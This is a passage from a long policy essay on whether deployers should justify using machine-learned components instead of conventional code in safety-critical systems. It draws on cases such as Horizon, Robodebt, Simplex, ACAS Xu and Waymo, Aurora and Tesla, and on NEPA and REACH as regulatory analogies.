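The baseline in Sweden was a human process, and the trial is strong evidence for the AI over that baseline. It did not test whether hand-written rules could have done as well. A screening clinic that had to justify the AI against conventional code would struggle to find a purely conventional product to compare it with, and would learn more from comparing the AI with the clinic's own radiologists.

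The history of CAD is less helpful to opponents of a duty. According to Lehman and colleagues, fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms involved CAD in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 CAD was used in 74% of screening mammograms among its patients. CAD cost more than $400 million a year, though there was little evidence that it improved accuracy. If clinics had needed to show a benefit first, much of that money might have been spent on something else.

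### Conventional code also does harm

Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to British post offices, contained no neural network. In the first volume of its final report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that bugs made branch accounts show gains and losses that did not exist, and that some employees of Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this. The Post Office nevertheless treated the shortfalls as real and pursued the people who ran the branches. The Irish Times' *UK Post Office scandal report finds dozens contemplated suicide over their experiences* (2025) puts the number wrongly accused at more than 1,000. Courts convicted hundreds of them. According to the inquiry, at least 13 people are thought to have taken their own lives (Scottish Legal News, *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*).

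Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong without any bug in its code. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held a figure for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated any mismatch as a sign of overpayment. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would truthfully report no income while on benefits. The formula assigned them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those on benefits, and so produced a debt they had to disprove. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Any programmer could have checked the division, and a formal proof would have confirmed that the code met its specification.

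These cases are the basis for the argument that rules should target risk rather than technique. A duty that applied only to learned components would have covered neither system. A list of safety-relevant functions would also have left them out, since neither controlled a machine and few people would have expected accounting software to lead to deaths.

Regulators can apply this principle by specifying the result. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes an American rule that requires new cars to brake automatically when a collision, including one with a pedestrian, is imminent and the driver does not brake. The rule sets minimum performance standards, and most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. A regulator can test whether the car stops without first asking how its software was developed.

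The argument is right about scope, but it doesn't show that technique is irrelevant. Two disasters don't show whether conventional code fails more or less often than learned components, and exempting learned components would not have helped anyone accused because of Horizon. If anything, the cases support asking more of conventional code. Performance tests also have the limits described earlier, and how far results from a dummy on a test track generalise depends partly on how engineers built the software. A regulator can apply the same rule to every technique and still find that a network needs more evidence to satisfy it.

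### What a duty would cost

The largest potential harm from a duty to justify is delay, and the Swedish trial allows a rough estimate of its size. Interval cancers ran at 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI. If these were the 19.5% of cancers that screening missed, then screening found about 6.4 per 1,000. The same calculation gives about 5.0 for the group screened without AI. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would therefore find about 140 fewer cancers at screening if it adopted the AI a year later. Many of those cancers would have caused harm, though some would have grown too slowly to do so.

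The length of the delay depends on what the duty requires. The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. A clinic that only had to record its reasons could have started using the software near the beginning of that period, while one that had to prove an improvement might have waited nearly five years. By then, the software on sale would have been different from the software tested in the trial.

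Paperwork is a smaller burden, but it falls unevenly. A supplier can write one comparison and reuse it for a thousand customers, but a warehouse with a single truck has to work out whether that comparison fits its aisles. The warehouse may well sign whatever the supplier sends without thinking it through.

The bias towards the status quo is harder to see. If only the camera requires a written justification, some engineers will pick the scanner to avoid writing one, and nobody will count the accidents that the camera would have prevented. The UK's nuclear regulator warns in its AI policy about "overly conservative thinking" that keeps existing methods in place and shuts out more effective ones (ONR, 2024).

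That warning doesn't fully support the case against a duty. ONR blames the industry's preconceptions about what a regulator will accept, and its remedy is to talk to people in the industry earlier and more openly. In the same policy, ONR still expects operators to adequately justify what they use, including AI. A clearly written duty might reduce this caution, because an engineer who knows what the file must contain has less reason to guess. Requiring a short record for the scanner as well would remove most of the remaining bias, but it would add paperwork.

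### When conventional code gets cheaper

Part of the cost argument is out of date. Building a conventional version just for comparison used to be expensive because programmers had to write it. AI now writes much of the world's new conventional code, and systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve search automatically for better programs. Vibecheck, the AI-assisted verifier that took two months to build, suggests how quickly a small group can now produce demanding software. The excuse that a conventional baseline would take too long to build is weaker than it was a few years ago.

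Using AI to write the code saves less on a safety function than on a website, because a scanner's stop rule is short and much of the expense lies in the sensor, the tests and the certificate. It also weakens one reason for preferring conventional code, which is that people have reviewed it line by line. An AI can write 50,000 lines overnight, much faster than people can review them.

Formal proof could replace some of the reviewing, since a computer can check a proof however long the program is. But a proof needs a specification, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned components, still calls specification the bottleneck. It proposes that AI models draft the requirements, but warns that a draft can be valid in form and still misstate what people wanted or leave out an important exception. For the warehouse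 truck, an AI might write that the truck must stop when an object enters the field, but omit that a heavier load needs a longer field. The proof would then succeed even though the loaded truck would stop too late.

Cheaper code therefore helps most with functions that someone can already specify. It could make matters worse for pedestrian detection, because an AI could generate an enormous program of explicit rules about shapes and edges. The program would count as conventional code because nobody trained it on images. A strict duty might then require a deployer to prefer it to a neural network, although no engineer could follow it or fully specify what it was supposed to do.

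### A duty is not a ban

Supporters reply that most of these objections treat a duty to justify as a prohibition. Salay and Czarnecki, who explain why nobody can specify a pedestrian, also propose a duty. Before using machine learning for a safety requirement, developers would have to assess whether a programmed component could acceptably meet it, and if so, they would have to program it. They would therefore have to program the detection of obstacles within ten metres, but they could use machine learning to detect pedestrians, with a justification that could be a paragraph long.

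The reply works well for functions that lack a specification, where the duty is easy to meet because the justification is obvious. It is weaker where both a learned component and conventional code would work, because Salay and Czarnecki propose a strict duty, which bans a better camera wherever a scanner is acceptable.

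## Hybrid designs: how they work and where they were chosen

Even under a strict duty, a warehouse could probably add a better camera as long as it kept the scanner. In a hybrid design like this, the learned component does work that nobody can specify, and conventional code limits the harm that component can do. Such a design can settle much of the dispute, but engineers use "hybrid" for several arrangements, and the share of the learned component's errors that the code can prevent ranges from almost all to very few.

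### A learned component proposes and code checks

The learned component receives the sensor data and suggests an action, such as a path for the truck. Conventional code checks the suggestion against written limits, then passes it on if it is within them and blocks it otherwise.

Google used this arrangement in 2018, when it gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in some of its data centres. Neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use and recommended the best ones. Before carrying out each instruction, the local control system checked it against limits the operators had set. Google chose this design for buildings it operated itself, and the case was fairly easy because a cooling system that rejects an instruction can usually keep its existing settings for a while.

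Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving lorries, mixes the two kinds of software more closely. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that Aurora's system generates many possible manoeuvres, ranks them and follows the best, then repeats the process many times a second. It generates only paths that a lorry could physically drive. The ranking applies other limits, such as a rule that the lorry must not avoid one collision by causing another. The ranking is mostly learned from expert human drivers, with written rules added.

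Aurora's reasons for the split are close to the distinction between functions that someone can specify and functions that nobody can. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, points out that "stop at red lights" is a clear rule, so Aurora writes it as an invariant, a condition that must hold at all times. No such rule covers changing lanes in heavy traffic, where a driver who slows slightly may or may not be making room, so Aurora leaves that judgement to the learned part. Bagnell adds that written rules are particularly useful in rare situations, such as a car coming the wrong way down a motorway, because there are few examples to learn from.

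The arrangement fails if the limits are too loose and the code allows a dangerous action that nobody thought to forbid, or if they are too tight and it blocks a good one, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a child. The code also needs something safe to do after it blocks a proposal, and a lorry at motorway speed can't just keep its existing settings.

### A monitor switches to a backup controller

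The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, supplies that safe alternative. It has two complete controllers. One performs well but is too complex to verify, and it normally runs the machine. The other is slower or less efficient but simple enough to verify. A runtime monitor switches control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover. The complex controller can be a neural network, but it can also be conventional code that has grown too large to verify.

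The difficult part is working out when to switch. Suppose a neural network drives the warehouse truck at 2 metres per second, and the backup controller only brakes, at 1 metre per second squared. The braking distance is v²/2a, or 2 metres. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the truck covers another 0.6 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the truck moves 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch when an obstacle is within 2.8 metres. If the threshold were 2.6 metres, the switch might not happen until the obstacle was 2.4 metres away, and the truck would hit it.

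That calculation is for a pallet, which doesn't move. A person walking towards the truck at 1.6 metres per second covers another 3.8 metres in the 2.4 seconds the truck takes to stop, so the switching distance rises to about 6.6 metres. In a busy aisle, the backup would be in control much of the time and the warehouse would get little benefit from the network. Most of the engineering in a Simplex design goes into making the switching distance as short as is safe.

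Simplex protects people from almost anything the complex controller does, including behaviour nobody anticipated, provided the monitor has accurate information about the machine's state and the backup is safe. If a wet floor halved the truck's braking force, its braking distance would double to 4 metres, and a monitor set for a dry floor would switch to the backup too late. Stopping is also a much better fallback in a warehouse than on a motorway. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal American crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary, so it is unclear whether they had stopped as a precaution.

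### Learned perception feeds programmed control

In this design, the network receives the camera images and produces a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Conventional code then uses the list to determine whether the truck should brake. The factory robot arm in the PROTECT project, which slows for people but not for driverless vehicles, divides the work in roughly the same way.

This design is appealing because engineers can verify the control code thoroughly. They might prove that the truck will stop for every person on the list. But the proof depends on the list being right. If the network misses someone, the truck will drive into them even though the code is working correctly. Written rules don't solve this problem, because they refer to things that only the network can find. As Bagnell puts it, engineers can write a rule against leaving the roadway only if the system has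 a meaningful notion of "roadway".

This arrangement therefore protects against a faulty network less than the other hybrids do, even though it may contain the most conventional code. A deployer could truthfully report that 95% of a truck's software was hand-written and verified when the truck's safety depended almost entirely on the other 5%.

### Learning before deployment only

In some projects, AI helps engineers find a good program and then takes no part in running it. Google's scheduling code is a good example. A system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while much of its memory is still free, that memory is stranded, because no further job can use it. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for searching for better programs, looked for a better rule for choosing machines, and the rule it found fits on one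 line. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is:

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg places jobs partly by score, and a higher score is better. Suppose a job would take half the free processor capacity and half the free memory on machine A. The score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On machine B, the job would take half the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The job goes to A, which leaves B's memory free for a job that needs it. Anyone who can do this arithmetic can see why the job went to A.

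Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search, then introduced it everywhere. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. By Google's account, this code found by AI performed better than both the conventional rule already in use and a neural network trained by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning). Google preferred it to the network for its performance and because it was easier to understand, debug and predict. The 0.7% figure doesn't measure how much better the rule performed than the network.

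The code that runs in the data centre is conventional, so a duty to justify learned components would not apply to it. It can still fail if future workloads differ from those in the simulator, but the consequences would be mild. Borg applies the score only to machines that it has already found able to run the job, so a bad score wastes capacity but cannot send a job to a machine without room for it.

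The method suits problems with a few numerical inputs and a simulator that can score thousands of candidate programs. It probably would not produce a one-line rule for finding a person in a photograph. But some deployers considering a neural network could ask an AI to search for a program instead, which was hardly practical a few years ago.

### How much a second channel adds

Hybrids often use two channels, such as a camera and a scanner, either of which can stop the truck. Suppose each one misses 1 person in 100. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is:

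0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Combining two mediocre detectors this way could in principle produce a very good one. It would also make testing far easier, because demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure, while demonstrating 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

But failures are rarely independent. Thick dust can blind a camera and a laser together, and both may lose power through the same loose connector. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both. The shared failures happen with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other nine tenths, 0.009 for each channel, are still independent. The chance that both channels miss is now:

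0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 900

The pair is still about nine times better than one channel alone, but about eleven times worse than the figure from simple multiplication. Nearly all the remaining failures are shared, so improving the individual detectors achieves little. Making the independent failures in both channels ten times rarer would only improve the pair's failure rate to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared fraction to a twentieth instead would improve it to about 1 in 1,700. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would also leave it at about 1 in 1,000.

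Deployers most need to know what fraction of failures the two channels share, but usually nobody has measured it. Measuring it directly requires collecting cases in which both channels failed, and these are rare in a good design. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs is a reason not to assume the fraction is small.

A checker that shares the planner's perception is an extreme case. Suppose the truck's network misses 1 person in 100, and when it does detect someone, the planning software produces a dangerous path 1 time in 100. Together these faults endanger about 1 person in 50. An engineer adds a checker that catches all the planning errors but reads the same list of objects as the planner. The truck still endangers 1 person in 100, because a path through someone missing from the list looks clear. If the checker instead uses its own scanner, which independently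 misses 1 person in 100, the figure falls to about 1 in 5,000.

A second channel also makes the truck stop needlessly more often. If each channel causes two needless stops an hour, the pair will cause nearly four, and staff may be tempted to switch one channel off.

### ACAS Xu: three ways to store the same answers

Researchers have compared a hybrid with purely learned and purely conventional versions most thoroughly for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its small neural networks are often used to test verification tools. The conventional version looks up its advice in tables that engineers calculated in advance, which also serve as the specification. The tables' inputs are the distance and angles between the two aircraft, their speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation and the previous advice. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak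 or strong turn to the left or right.

The tables are too big for recent flight-management computers, which have 512 MB of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) put the memory needed at 4 GB or more in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

Neural networks are one way to shrink the ACAS Xu lookup tables. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a set of 45 networks that approximate the tables in about 3 MB and warn the aircraft earlier. However, the networks can give wrong advice. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of them with the tables entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time where the tables advised no action, but only 57% to 70% where they advised a turn. Most encounters need no action, so a single average would have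 hidden how often the networks were wrong when a turn was needed.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed keeping the networks and finding out beforehand where they go wrong. They divided the possible encounters into boxes, 304,000 of them in a reduced version with both aircraft at fixed speeds. For each box, they used verification tools to try to prove that the network would never give advice that the table did not also give in that box. If the proof failed, they stored the table entries for that box on board. In flight, a short piece of code checks whether the current encounter falls in a stored box. The system uses the table if it does and the network otherwise.

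This resembles Simplex, but the monitor's task is much easier. Engineers have already mapped where the network can go wrong, so the monitor doesn't have to detect errors as they happen.

Christensen and colleagues report that one of the best versions needed about 122 MB for its networks and 162 kB for the stored entries. Before the stored entries corrected them, the networks agreed with the tables 95.4% of the time. The corrected hybrid matched the tables throughout the reduced problem and, unlike the tables, fitted in memory. Damour and colleagues also argued that it could meet certification requirements, but this was a proposal to certifiers, not an approval from them.

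Christensen and colleagues built their own versions for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbing or descending. The turning version takes about 5 MB. For the climbing version, the networks got 97.77% of about 36 million entries right. Storing the roughly 800,000 they got wrong took up over 99% of the system's 230 MB. They stress that the real systems have many more possible encounters and would need more memory. Their guarantee covers only the encounters listed in the tables, and the software rounds any encounter in between to the nearest listed one.

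Even a terrible network would be safe in this design, because the stored table would grow to cover its mistakes. The network's quality affects how much storage the system needs, but not its accuracy. Few hybrids have this property, and this one does only because someone had already written down the right answer for every listed encounter, whereas no such table exists for pedestrians.

Damour and colleagues noted in 2021 that everyone who had tried to compress the tables had used neural networks. Boniol and colleagues have since tried a conventional method, the binary decision diagram. It stores a table as a series of yes-or-no questions and merges branches that lead to the same answers. Large regions of the tables contain the same advice, so many branches can be merged. Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, or about 12 MB for all five, with no change in the advice. On average,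 the diagrams also ran faster than the networks on every device tested. Boniol and colleagues report that the hybrid needs at least 65 MB per table, but they took that figure from another study instead of measuring it.

The diagrams store only the best advisory, without the scores for the alternatives, but ACAS Xu needs those scores when it has to avoid several aircraft at once. For a single intruder, though, the hybrid now looks like an unnecessary use of neural networks. A justification for a learned component can go out of date even if the component never changes. In 2021, a deployer who compared the hybrid with the full tables would have found it justified, because nobody had yet tried the better conventional option.

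The generated program is also unusual for conventional code in that nobody will read its roughly 1.5 million lines of C. Its developers trust it instead because the tables are a complete specification and they checked the program's output against every entry.

Matching the tables may still not be enough, because a perfect copy, whether hybrid or conventional, reproduces any bad advice they contain. Boniol and colleagues checked ten safety properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the networks, and four failed on at least one of the original tables. Either the tables contain bad advice or the proposed properties were too strict.

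### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Road driving has no table of correct actions to check against, so hybrid designs for cars are harder to assess. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects "pure end-to-end" driving, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks every path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can override the model.

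Waymo describes the checking layer as "AI-based" and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so one learned component is partly checking another. It is also unclear how independent the two are, because according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the same underlying model generates both the paths and the signals for validating them. The check could still catch a badly planned path, but if the shared model failed to register a cyclist, the cyclist might be missing from both the plan and the check. The cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, so one blinded sensor is less likely to hide the cyclist completely.

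Waymo reports more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, but that comparison doesn't show that its hybrid is safer than an end-to-end network would be. Waymo has apparently compared the two. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that end-to-end networks on their own had fallen short of the company's safety standard. Thirumalai gave no figures, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would also protect its lead over newer rivals.

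Aurora's choice has less public evidence to support it. Neither Urmson nor Bagnell gives test results comparing the hybrid with a purely learned or purely programmed driver. FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* reports that Aurora published a 75-page safety report before its planned launch in Texas and considered completing its own safety case a critical step. Torc, another developer of self-driving lorries, also surrounds its learned driving software with hand-written rules. It values these rules because people can verify them, but admits that writing them is slow manual work. All three companies chose hybrids as developers or operators, and none describes an outside certifier choosing the design.

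### Why a list of successes misleads

Nearly every case so far comes from an organisation that built a hybrid and liked it enough to write about it. Teams that tried one and went back to plain code rarely report it, and companies whose hybrids failed badly may no longer exist. Twenty published successes could have come from 25 attempts or from 200, so these cases show that hybrids sometimes work but not how often.

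The same bias affects the comparisons within each case. People who develop a hybrid usually choose what to compare it with, and they have little reason to spend months improving the alternative. ACAS Xu is unusual because other researchers later did that work, which doesn't happen with a company's private tests.

A fairer sample would include everyone who attempted the same task, whatever design they chose. For self-driving cars, it would include the best-known company to abandon hand-written driving code.

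### Tesla's end-to-end network

Tesla used to combine neural networks with a large amount of control code written by engineers. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced this code with an end-to-end network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the older, modular approach had been much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve, a British company with a similar approach, argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities.

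This is serious evidence against hybrids. Tesla had already paid for conventional code that its engineers could debug more easily, but they gave it up because they thought a network would drive better. Urmson predicts that developers of such systems will end up adding small pieces of conventional code to the network's output, for example to make the car stop fully at stop signs.

Tesla's safety record since then is hard to interpret. In October 2025, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, began investigating 2.88 million cars with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system, which a human driver has to supervise. China's state news agency, Xinhua (新华社), reported in *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) that the regulator was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

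These reports bear on the choice of architecture because Aurora writes the rule for stopping at red lights by hand. Some owners complained that the system had not recognised the signal correctly, and others that it had not stopped fully at a red light. A written rule could help with the second fault but not the first, because the rule would depend on the same perception. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes a petition to NHTSA that raises a similar issue and concerns about 1,000 vehicles. A school-zone speed limit is also easy to write as code, but the regulator was still reviewing the claim in October.

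Another investigation has more to do with sensors than with the software's design. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese outlet's summary of American reporting, describes an inquiry into about 3.2 million Teslas and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras. Tesla announced in 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two of its models, and NHTSA has demanded the records behind an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us". If the missing radar caused these crashes, cars running hand-written driving code with the same cameras might have crashed too.

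Individual crashes can mislead even more. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported in June that a Tesla using an automated driving feature had hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Anyone counting crashes then would have blamed the software, but Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators later found the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. In October, Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) reported another fatal crash, in which Tesla's data showed driver assistance switched on. Tesla redacted part of that record as well, and "Autopilot/FSD" covers more than one product, so it isn't certain that the end-to-end network was driving.

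These counts are not crash rates, so fourteen crashes among 2.88 million cars could be many or few, depending on how far the cars drove with the system on and how often a driver intervened in time. Comparing Tesla with Waymo would not isolate the effect of the software either, because Waymo's cars have more sensors and no human driver. Tesla could make a better comparison using its own cars, which ran the hand-written code and then the network, often with the same cameras. Crash rates per mile before and after the change, on similar roads, would be fairly good evidence of what the code had contributed.

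## Environmental and chemical law: comparing alternatives and substituting safer ones

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required American federal agencies to compare alternatives before they build, fund or approve major projects. It resembles the mildest duty to justify a learned component, because an agency has to study the alternatives but can then reject all of them. European chemicals law is closer to the strict duty, because a company that wants to keep using certain dangerous substances usually has to show that no suitable alternative exists. Both laws are old enough to give some idea of what such duties cost and, less clearly, what they achieve.

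### How an American environmental review works

Suppose a federal agency is considering a road across a wetland. It begins with a statement of purpose and need, which sets out what the road is for. It then identifies reasonable alternatives, such as taking a different route or widening an existing road. These must be feasible and meet that purpose. One alternative is always to do nothing, and since 2023 the statute has required agencies to analyse any environmental harm that doing nothing would cause.

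The agency compares the options in an environmental impact statement, publishes a draft and responds to comments. It announces its choice in a record of decision, which opponents can challenge in federal court.

Most reviews are much shorter than this. An agency can write a briefer environmental assessment when it expects no significant effects or is unsure whether there will be any, as the Council on Environmental Quality explains in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It can also exclude categories of action that normally have no significant effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that about 95% of reviews relied on these exclusions and fewer than 1% involved a full impact statement.

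NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. It requires a "hard look" at a project's effects but sets no environmental limits on the project, as Dobkin (2025) explains in *NEPA Narrowed*. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court wrote that the Forest Service could have issued the permit despite the loss of the area's entire mule deer herd, as long as it had followed the procedure.

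### Whoever writes the purpose can settle the outcome

An agency only has to study alternatives that meet its stated purpose, so a narrow purpose can rule out alternatives before they are compared. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the Federal Aviation Administration was reviewing the expansion of Toledo's airport for a cargo company's new hub. It defined its goal as helping to launch that hub in Toledo, which ruled out other cities' airports and left two options to examine in depth, approving the expansion or not. A federal appeals court upheld the review but warned that agencies may not define their goals so narrowly that only one option could meet them.

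Another appeals court enforced that limit in *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps treated the project's purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never examined whether two smaller sources would be enough. The court held that the Corps should have examined that alternative.

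In both cases, the agency largely adopted the purpose given by the people who wanted the project. A deployer would have the same control over a comparison if it could set the requirement that its truck must stop for people and nothing else.

### What courts check after Seven County

The effect of a duty to look also depends on how closely anyone checks the result, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to check less closely. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway for carrying crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had studied the railway and approved it without analysing in detail the effects of the extra drilling and refining it would bring. An appeals court threw out the approval for that reason. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition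 v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

The majority told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on nearly every part of a review, including which alternatives to study. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains that courts now mainly ask whether the agency's final decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained". A review that missed something major or was written in bad faith could still fail.

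The case did not test those limits. Three justices reached the same result without the extra deference, because the board had no power to reject a railway over the cargo it would carry. The dispute also concerned the project's effects, not alternatives to it, so the ruling bears on alternatives only through the majority's general language.

Commentators disagree about how much has changed. The law-review essay *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* argues that the ruling cuts NEPA back significantly under the guise of a "course correction". An article from the libertarian Cato Institute, named after the case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, welcomes the ruling because some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a powerful means of blocking infrastructure. It adds that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour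 of a NEPA challenge.

The government-wide rules for carrying out the statute are also gone. In January 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that advises on NEPA, finalized its removal of regulations that dated from 1978. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order that told the council to issue regulations, and the council concluded that without that order it had no authority to bind other agencies. It kept to its decision after receiving about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters.

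NEPA still requires agencies to study feasible alternatives, but many of the details now depend on each agency's own procedures. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* reports that the council's replacement guidance is not binding.

The old regulations made agencies identify the environmentally preferable option even when they chose a different one, and a similar requirement would be useful in a duty to justify. A warehouse manager who had to write "the scanner would miss fewer people, but the camera is cheaper" might well reconsider, even though the rule would still allow the camera.

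### The time and length of reviews

The Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, with a median of three and a half. It also reported that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. Some of that time had little to do with NEPA, because a project's funding or design can change during a review. In 2023 Congress limited impact statements to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for extraordinarily complex projects.

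Dobkin attributes much of the growth to litigation, which has made reviews broader and more complex. Yet lawsuits are rare: research cited by Columbia Law School found that opponents challenged only one in 450 NEPA decisions in court between 2001 and 2013. Litigation could still explain the growth, because an agency that fears a lawsuit may write hundreds of pages to avoid one. A rule-maker who wanted short records about learned components would therefore do better to limit their length and exclude low-risk uses from the start than to rely on deployers to keep them brief.

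These figures measure only the burden of the reviews. It is much harder to tell whether reviews make projects less harmful, because nobody can observe what an agency would have approved without a review.

### REACH: the applicant has to rule out alternatives

Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, companies need authorisation from the European Commission to use listed substances of very high concern after a cut-off date. One way to get authorisation is to show that the company adequately controls the risk, but this option is unavailable for many of the worst substances, such as carcinogens with no known safe level of exposure.

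For those, the company has to show that the social and economic benefits of its use outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative substances or technologies exist. Whether an alternative is suitable depends on whether switching to it would reduce the overall risk and whether it is technically and economically feasible. The company submits an analysis of alternatives, two expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency give opinions on the application, and the Commission decides.

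Two court cases clarified what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In *Sweden v Commission*, the Commission had authorised two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, for uses that included industrial paints and road markings. Sweden argued that safer pigments were already on the market. The Commission had tried to account for such alternatives by limiting the authorisation to cases where only lead chromates could deliver the required performance.

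The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2019. It took the limit as a sign that the Commission had not finished examining whether alternatives existed, and held that remaining doubt counts against the applicant. The Court of Justice largely upheld the judgment in 2021. Under the same rule, a warehouse that wanted to keep its camera network would have to show that a scanner would not work in its aisles, not just that it might not.

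*Parliament v Commission* (2023) concerned chromium trioxide, a carcinogen that companies use to give metal a hard, corrosion-resistant surface. A group of suppliers applied for authorisation on behalf of many customers and described the uses very broadly. The expert committee could not rule out that alternatives would work for some applications within those uses, but the Commission granted the authorisation anyway. The Court of Justice annulled most of it, but left it in force for a year so that companies would not have to stop using the chemical suddenly.

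A supplier of camera networks would face the same temptation. One justification covering "detecting people in warehouses" would take far less work than a thousand separate ones, but it could conceal the sites where a scanner would have worked. It would help to describe the use more narrowly, by aisle width, truck speed and whether anyone works above or below the scanner's plane.

Despite the strict wording, the Commission granted nearly all the applications it decided in the scheme's first decade. This approval rate is hard to interpret, because companies with a workable alternative may switch without applying. But in both court cases, the Commission had granted authorisations while doubts about alternatives remained, so at least some of the approvals reflect leniency.

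When California lists a consumer product because of a chemical in it, the manufacturer has to analyse whether it can remove or replace that chemical. The regulator then decides how to respond, with options from no action to a ban on sales, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Material Concerns* explains. The regulator can therefore accept a product whose alternatives are worse, but companies cannot tell beforehand what result will be good enough.

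### Safer technology at American chemical plants

In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule requiring refineries and chemical manufacturers that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to compare alternatives and act on what they find. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to undo much of that rule, describes these duties.

All plants in the most heavily regulated tier of these two industries must evaluate safer technologies. A smaller group, 662 facilities by the EPA's count, must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable. It includes refineries that use hydrogen fluoride for alkylation and plants that have recently had an accident. Each facility in this group must then adopt at least one protective measure of a sufficiently reliable kind.

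The analysis sorts measures by how they work. An inherently safer design reduces the hazard itself, for instance by storing less of a toxic chemical or using a milder one. Passive measures, such as blast walls, protect people without needing to be activated. Active measures, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, have to detect a problem and respond. Procedural measures depend on people following instructions.

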